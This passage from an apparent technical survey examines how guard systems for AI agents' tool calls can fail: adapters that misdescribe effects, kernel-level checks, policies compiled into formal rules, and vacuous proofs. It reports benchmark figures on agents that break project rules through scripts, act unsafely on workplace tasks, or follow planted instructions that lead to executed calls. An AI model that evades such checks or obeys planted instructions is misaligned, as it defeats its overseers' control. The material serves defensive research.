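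The adapter's author therefore needs to know how each tool handles retries and cancellations, but tool descriptions seldom give enough detail. Trofimov and Novikov examined 98,291 tools available through the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Many of the tools carry the standard's annotations about their behaviour, but these are coarse hints and cannot fully express any of the properties needed to rule out duplicate payments and similar failures.

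### Narrow tools and shell commands

A refund tool that takes an order, an amount and a currency can have only a few kinds of effect, and a developer can list them. A shell command is a small program whose effects depend on the files, settings and other programs on the machine. By Rice's theorem, no adapter can work out the exact effects of every such program. The adapter must either let γ(a) include almost anything, which makes the policy deny nearly every command, or leave out some effects and break the coverage condition. Moon and Varshney likewise conclude that the strength of their guarantee depends on how narrow an interface the developer exposes.

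For DTap, the benchmark of planted instructions, Sankar and colleagues wrote contracts for 199 tools. Each contract lists the allowed arguments and the effects on particular resources, such as reading a record or placing a trade. LEANGUARD denies any call whose effects it can't determine, such as a general shell command. PACE also breaks each call into listed effects. It treats an operation missing from its model as unknown, and as unsafe if it might be irreversible. This protects against gaps that PACE can recognise, but not against a side effect missing from the description of a known tool. Li and colleagues limit their guarantees to the effects and data flows that the model represents.

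Replacing the shell with narrow tools helps only if the tools' effects are also narrow. A coding agent might have a "run tests" tool that takes no arguments and always starts the same command. But the agent also writes the test files, so the command runs whatever code they contain. An accurate action model has to include everything that code could do, unless a sandbox limits it.

### Enforcing closer to the effect

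Another approach is to check what a command does as it runs. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) places checks inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. The kernel can check an attempt to delete a file whether the agent called a delete tool or ran a script that deletes it. The modelled action, "delete this file", is then almost the same as the real effect, so the adapter has little to interpret.

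However, the kernel can't observe everything a rule refers to. Zheng and colleagues found 1,361 rules in the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents.

| What the rule concerns | Example | Share of rules |
|---|---|---|
| reasoning or communication | explain the reasons before making changes | 17% |
| the contents of files | prefer one way of declaring variables | 38% |
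| a single operating-system event | never push directly to the main branch | 29% |
| several events, in order or linked by data | run all the tests before committing | 16% |

ActPlane can enforce the last two kinds of rule, which account for 607 rules, or 45% of the total. Of the 1,127 rules that concern files or events, 73.6% depend on context they leave out, such as which command runs the tests or what the user has authorised. Someone has to supply that context, and a mistake creates a false match between the rule and the real event, much as a faulty adapter does. In ActPlane, a language model reads the project and then writes the concrete rules. Its rules compiled in all 607 cases, but a rule that compiles can still have the wrong meaning.

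Zheng and colleagues tested 38 of the rules on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions. In 114 of these, the agent broke a rule directly, through a script or inside another file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of the violations, while three methods that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. It intervened wrongly in 18 of the 76 harmless sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the other methods. Overly broad rules caused 17 of those 18 errors. The kernel checks themselves added 1.9% to 8.4% to running time.

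On a separate benchmark of 361 workplace tasks, an agent without enforcement behaved unsafely in 106. ActPlane stopped 78 of these. The remaining 28 included harmful messages, harmful file contents, and changes inside services such as databases, which ActPlane's checks didn't observe. ActPlane also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without enforcement.

The refund tool shows why the lowest level isn't always the best one. If the host contacts the payment service over an encrypted connection, the kernel can identify the service but can't distinguish a refund of 80 from one of 8,000. The payment service has access to the amount and the currency, so a final limit on refunds belongs there.

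### Testing the adapter against the tool

A developer can test the adapter directly against the coverage condition by sending a raw call to a copy of the tool that moves no real money, recording the effect, and checking whether it is in γ(α(c)). For refunds, the test would compare the payee, amount and currency of each payment with the modelled action. One test customer with an account in pounds would have exposed the missing currency. Tests that call only the adapter can't find such a mistake, because they don't run the tool and so can't reveal its default.

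Like tests of a policy, these tests cover only the calls someone tries, and a test copy of the service may differ from the real one. They are still worth running on adapters beneath a verified policy, since Tether's bugs were found in that kind of code.

Shao and colleagues built a program that inspects an application's code, without running it, for tool calls that lack a necessary check. On 20 further applications, it found 86 of 112 known defects. It found every known case in which an adapter changed an argument's meaning, because the faulty code and the missing check belong in the same place. It was less successful with missing readiness checks, which may depend on code in several files. Of its 150 reports, 64 were false alarms, often because the check existed in code the program didn't inspect.

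A passing test applies only to the versions tested. If the payment provider changes its default currency, the adapter can become wrong even though nobody has edited it or the policy. The developer needs to repeat the comparison whenever the tool changes, and to pin the tool's version where the provider allows it.

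## Whether the formal rules match the written policy

Suppose a shop's written policy says that refunds of $100 or more need a manager's approval. Whoever formalises it writes "amount ≤ 100" for refunds that need no approval, and states the property as "no refund above 100 without approval". The solver's proof of this property is valid, but the agent can still refund exactly $100 without approval, which the written policy forbids. This can happen even if every field of the action matches the real payment, because the error is in how the rules translate the policy.

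A solver can't find this mistake from the rules and the property alone, because both contain the same misreading. Finding it requires comparing them with something else, such as the tools' definitions, a second translation, records of real work, or a person's reading of the document.

### From sentences to tool rules

Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into rules that a program checks before each tool call. It has four steps:

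1. A program splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes candidate rules for each clause. It does this five times, because its answers vary.
3. A program repairs or rejects candidates that could not work, then keeps those that a majority of the five runs produced.
4. A program writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from.

Each rule specifies one condition and the tools it restricts. A prohibition blocks a tool while the condition holds, and a precondition blocks it until the condition holds. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a prohibition on the tool that changes flights, with the condition "the cabin is basic economy". The model must choose each condition from a list that people wrote in advance, and it can only specify when to block a tool. When an earlier version let the model write rules freely, some were inverted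 and blocked what the policy permits.

The checks in step 3 need no solver. They use the candidate rule, the tools' definitions, and two tables that list which arguments each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. On the τ²-bench policies, they repaired or rejected 29 of 79 candidates for airline and 7 of 53 for retail.

| Defect | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| The rule blocks the tool that would satisfy its own condition | 0 | 4 |
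| The rule demands the customer's confirmation for a mere lookup | 5 | 0 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool lacks | 8 | 1 |
| No tool in the domain can ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule covers every tool and the program can't narrow it | 11 | 2 |

The first defect came from a retail clause that requires the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated. Because the rule also blocked the two lookup tools that authenticate customers, the agent could never have used any tool. The program repaired the rule by exempting those two tools.

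After the program merged duplicates and dropped candidates with too few votes, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues compiled one fixed set of candidates with and without the checks. Without the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not work. Checking is still necessary with a stronger model, since 6 of the 91 candidates from a frontier model also read an argument that the tool lacked.

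#### One missing argument, two opposite failures

A rule that reads a missing argument can fail in either direction. Suppose a payment tool calls its payee "account", but a rule reads "recipient":

- **The rule blocks for ever.** A precondition says "block until the recipient is a known payee". The call has no recipient, so the condition never becomes true and nobody can pay anyone.
- **The rule never fires.** A prohibition says "block when the recipient is unknown". With no recipient to test, the evaluator treats the condition as false, and every payment goes through.

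People will notice the first failure quickly because work stops, but the second gives no visible sign. Yu and colleagues ran into the second when they adapted the compiler to AgentDojo, and they fixed such rules by using a broader condition that reads an argument the tool does have. On the Slack tasks, the fix reduced the number of attacks that led to an executed call from 15 of 105 to none. It also cut the share of harmless tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%, because the broader condition blocks any target that the user didn't name.

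### What structural checks miss

These checks don't compare rules with the policy's text, so they can pass a rule that works as written but doesn't match the policy. For example, the airline's policy forbids passengers with basic economy tickets to change flights but lets them change cabin. One tool makes both changes, and the compiled basic-economy rule blocks it for both.

Yu and colleagues had also written 16 airline rules by hand, and these contained the same mistake. On recorded calls, the hand-written rules agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' refusals. The researchers found the mistake only by giving a language model the full policy and checking its objections against the booking records. This check confirmed four wrongful refusals, and in one of them the language model had misread the clause in the same way.

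A translation can also leave a clause out. The compiler produced candidate rules from 6 of the 8 sections in the airline policy and 8 of the 12 in the retail policy. On the retail tasks, enforcement reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the hand-written rules from 30.8% to 6.9%. Of the 40 violations that remained, 21 were of two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule. If a clause is missing from both the compiled and the hand-written rules, the measurement can't detect violations of it.

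### Asking a solver where two translations differ

If two people or models formalise the same policy separately, a solver can search for an action that one version allows and the other denies. Suppose one version of the shop's rule allows refunds without approval when "amount ≤ 100" and the other when "amount < 100". The solver returns a refund of exactly 100, and someone can check that case against the written policy. If both versions wrongly use "≤", the solver reports that they are equivalent and the mistake remains.

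*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to build test cases for agents from procedure manuals. For each part of a manual, a language model writes two descriptions. One is a model of the world, which states when the agent may call each tool and what each call changes. The other is a list of checks on the agent's calls in one concrete scenario. For example, a manual on buying hardware requires staff to use company stock when it has the item, so if the requested monitor is in stock, the checks forbid a purchase order.

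Z3 then searches for disagreements in both directions:

- **Forwards:** it looks for a sequence of calls that passes every check but uses a tool when the world model forbids it. The checks may be too weak, or the world model too strict.
- **Backwards:** it looks for a sequence that the world model permits and that fails exactly one check. That check may be too strict, or the world model too loose.

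Each disagreement comes with a concrete sequence. A language model decides which description is wrong and picks a fix from a limited set of edits. Any case still unresolved after five rounds goes to a person.

The system generated 703 cases across six domains, and 285 of them entered the benchmark. Anand and colleagues read every case that passed automatically and found none in which both descriptions contained the same invention, though they removed a few cases for other reasons. That is encouraging, but the same language model wrote both descriptions from the same text, so their errors are not fully independent. The search also covers only sequences of up to 16 calls. The researchers treat neither description as the truth and don't claim to certify that the checks match the manual.

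### A measured rate for translation

AWS's Automated Reasoning checks, which compare a chatbot's written answers with formal rules, also rely on repeated translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the two components.

The Policy Model Creator turns a document into variables and logical rules. It splits the text into passages, has a language model translate each one, and merges variables that seem to mean the same thing. A person can then review the rules in structured English, test them, and correct them.

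The Answer Verifier has several language models translate a question and its answer into premises P and a conclusion C. A solver compares the translations, and by default all three must agree. It then tests the claim against the policy's rules, M, and returns one of seven findings:

| Finding | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Too complex | the text or its translation exceeds a size limit |
| Translation ambiguous | the translations disagree |
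| No translations | the policy's variables can't express the text |
| Impossible | P contradicts M |
| Invalid | M and P together rule out C |
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Satisfiable | M and P leave C open |

In one example, a senior asks whether $35.40 is enough for a park visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The finding is "satisfiable" because the visitor can buy discounted credits and get in for $35.34. The chatbot's answer is right only if the visitor doesn't use credits.

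An and colleagues report soundness of 99.4%, defined as one minus the share of all decisions that wrongly find an answer "valid". They tested the system on 563 question-answer pairs based on ConditionalQA, a collection of questions about written policy documents, and nobody had corrected the formal rules beforehand. The system judged each pair three times, and 10 of the 1,689 decisions wrongly approved an answer.

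This is a measured error rate for translation and checking together on one dataset, not a proof of soundness in the strict sense, which permits no wrong "verified" at all. The denominator also favors cautious systems, since one that never answered "valid" would score 100%. This system found only 169 of the 1,131 valid cases (14.9%), and 94.4% of its "valid" answers were correct. AWS's guide for start-ups gives a higher figure, more than 99%, for the same kind of finding.

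Requiring the translations to agree reduced the number of wrongly approved answers from 27 to 10, although the system did recognise 28.0% of the valid answers with a single translation. A panel of three language-model judges wrongly approved 30 answers and recognised 32.4% of the valid ones. The researchers made the wrong answers mechanically, for example by deleting a condition or reversing a claim, and they acknowledge that a chatbot's real mistakes may look different.

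### What a person has to decide

An and colleagues also had a person spend several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy. On a test set of 62 statements and question-answer pairs, wrong approvals fell from two to none, and the share of valid cases recognised rose from 25.0% to 45.5%. About a third of the tests were new to the person making the corrections.

The "impossible" findings were especially useful. The document begins by denying refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and later grants them to passengers whom the airline refused to board. The language model had translated both as absolute rules, so they contradicted each other when a passenger was refused boarding. Another sentence offers a refund after a five-hour delay without making clear whether passengers who still travelled can claim it, and the airline has to decide this before the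 sentence can be translated correctly.

In *interwhen*, Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) try to reduce how much a person has to read. For each rule, a language model writes a short specification in Lean, the code that will check the agent, and a proof that the code always agrees with the specification. For the rule that refunds must go to the original payment method or a gift card, a person only has to compare the specification with that sentence, because Lean checks the proof. If the proof fails, the model tries again.

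On 114 telecom tasks, an agent scored 83.8% with these generated checks, 87.7% with Python checks that people had validated, and 32.2% with neither. The generated checks were useful, but neither these scores nor the Lean proof establishes that each specification matched its policy sentence.

Even a perfect translation can preserve a mistake in the document. The telecom policy limited a data top-up to at most 2 GB, while the benchmark required exactly 2 GB. Bhat and colleagues found such gaps by running the agent on ten training tasks and reading the records. They corrected the policy's text and generated the checks again, without editing the code, so that the document and the rules would still match. The corrections raised the score from 42.1% to 71.1%, though part of that gain comes from learning what the benchmark rewards.

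### Rules that hold because nothing happens

A mistranslation can make a policy useless and still leave its proofs intact. Consider the property that every allowed refund is approved:

> For every action: if the policy allows it, then approved = yes.

Suppose the document permits refunds for orders that are "delivered or lost", and the translator writes "delivered and lost". No order is both, so the formal policy allows nothing and no action can break the property. The solver then reports the property as verified, a result logicians call vacuous.

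Cedar's denies-all analysis would catch this mistake but not subtler ones. One telecom clause in the tests by Yu and colleagues told agents to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler turned it into a ban on sending requests while a bill *is* overdue. If we ask whether the policy allows any payment request, the answer is yes, because it allows requests to customers with nothing overdue. The test has to describe a legitimate action:

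> the policy allows the payment request and a bill is overdue

Under the inverted rule this query is unsatisfiable, which exposes the mistake. The refund policy needs a similar test for its main property:

> allowed and amount > 100 and approved

Here the solver might return an approved refund of 150 on an order of 200. If it found no approved large refund, the property about large refunds would hold only because the policy allowed none.

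One example doesn't show that all legitimate work gets through. For that, the owner can search for a legitimate action that the policy denies:

> approved and amount ≤ price and not allowed

If this is unsatisfiable, the rules allow every approved refund that does not exceed the price. But the owner has to state what counts as legitimate, and may misread the document again when doing so.

Records of past tool calls offer a partly independent test of the rules. Yu and colleagues replay their rules over calls from tasks that an unguarded agent completed successfully, and flag any rule that would have refused at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The inverted telecom rule had passed every structural check, but it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests. The same condition refused none of the 44 calls to the tool that resumes a suspended line. Replay can't test the rule for a tool with no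 recorded calls, such as one of the airline tools, and a successful task may contain calls that the policy forbids.

A single claim can also be vacuously valid if its premises contradict each other or the policy. The Answer Verifier therefore tests for "impossible" before "valid".

### Does translation only move the uncertainty?

A critic can argue that formal rules merely replace one unreliable judgement by a language model with another. This objection applies with some force to the system in *FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026). For each task, a language model breaks the user's request into small factual questions, answers those that a program can't answer directly from the agent's record, and writes conditions in Dafny. A solver then combines the answers. In one example, the solver detects that a hotel booking starts on 15 March although the flight arrives on the 16th. If the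 model had supplied the wrong arrival date, the solver's logic would still have been valid, but its verdict would have been wrong.

The system was more accurate than language-model judges by 16.6% on average, so splitting up the judgement seems to help. But the reference answers in the test came from a majority vote of three language models. One of them, Claude-4.5-Opus, was also the judge model in the main comparison, so the reference answers may share some of its errors.

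The objection is weaker when a model translates a policy once, before the agent starts work. An instruction planted in a customer's message can't alter a finished rule. The owner can also read the rules, test them, and correct a mistake for every later call, but has nothing comparable to inspect when a language model judges each call afresh. A careful reader could check and correct ten airline rules in an afternoon if each appeared next to its source sentence.

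This advantage shrinks as the policy grows. When An and colleagues ran the Policy Model Creator on a 274-page document, it produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables. A person could read them all, but would struggle to foresee how they interact. A mistake in a fixed rule also recurs every time the rule is applied, so an attacker who finds a refund that the translator overlooked can claim it repeatedly.

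The rules stay fixed only if the owner keeps the reviewed version. Yu and colleagues compiled the airline policy twice with the same model and all the checks on, and got ten rules the first time and eight the second. An owner who regenerates the rules after editing one sentence may therefore change the rules for other sentences too. Comparing the old and new rules with a solver would reveal any change in what the agent may do, and a person could then check each difference against the document.
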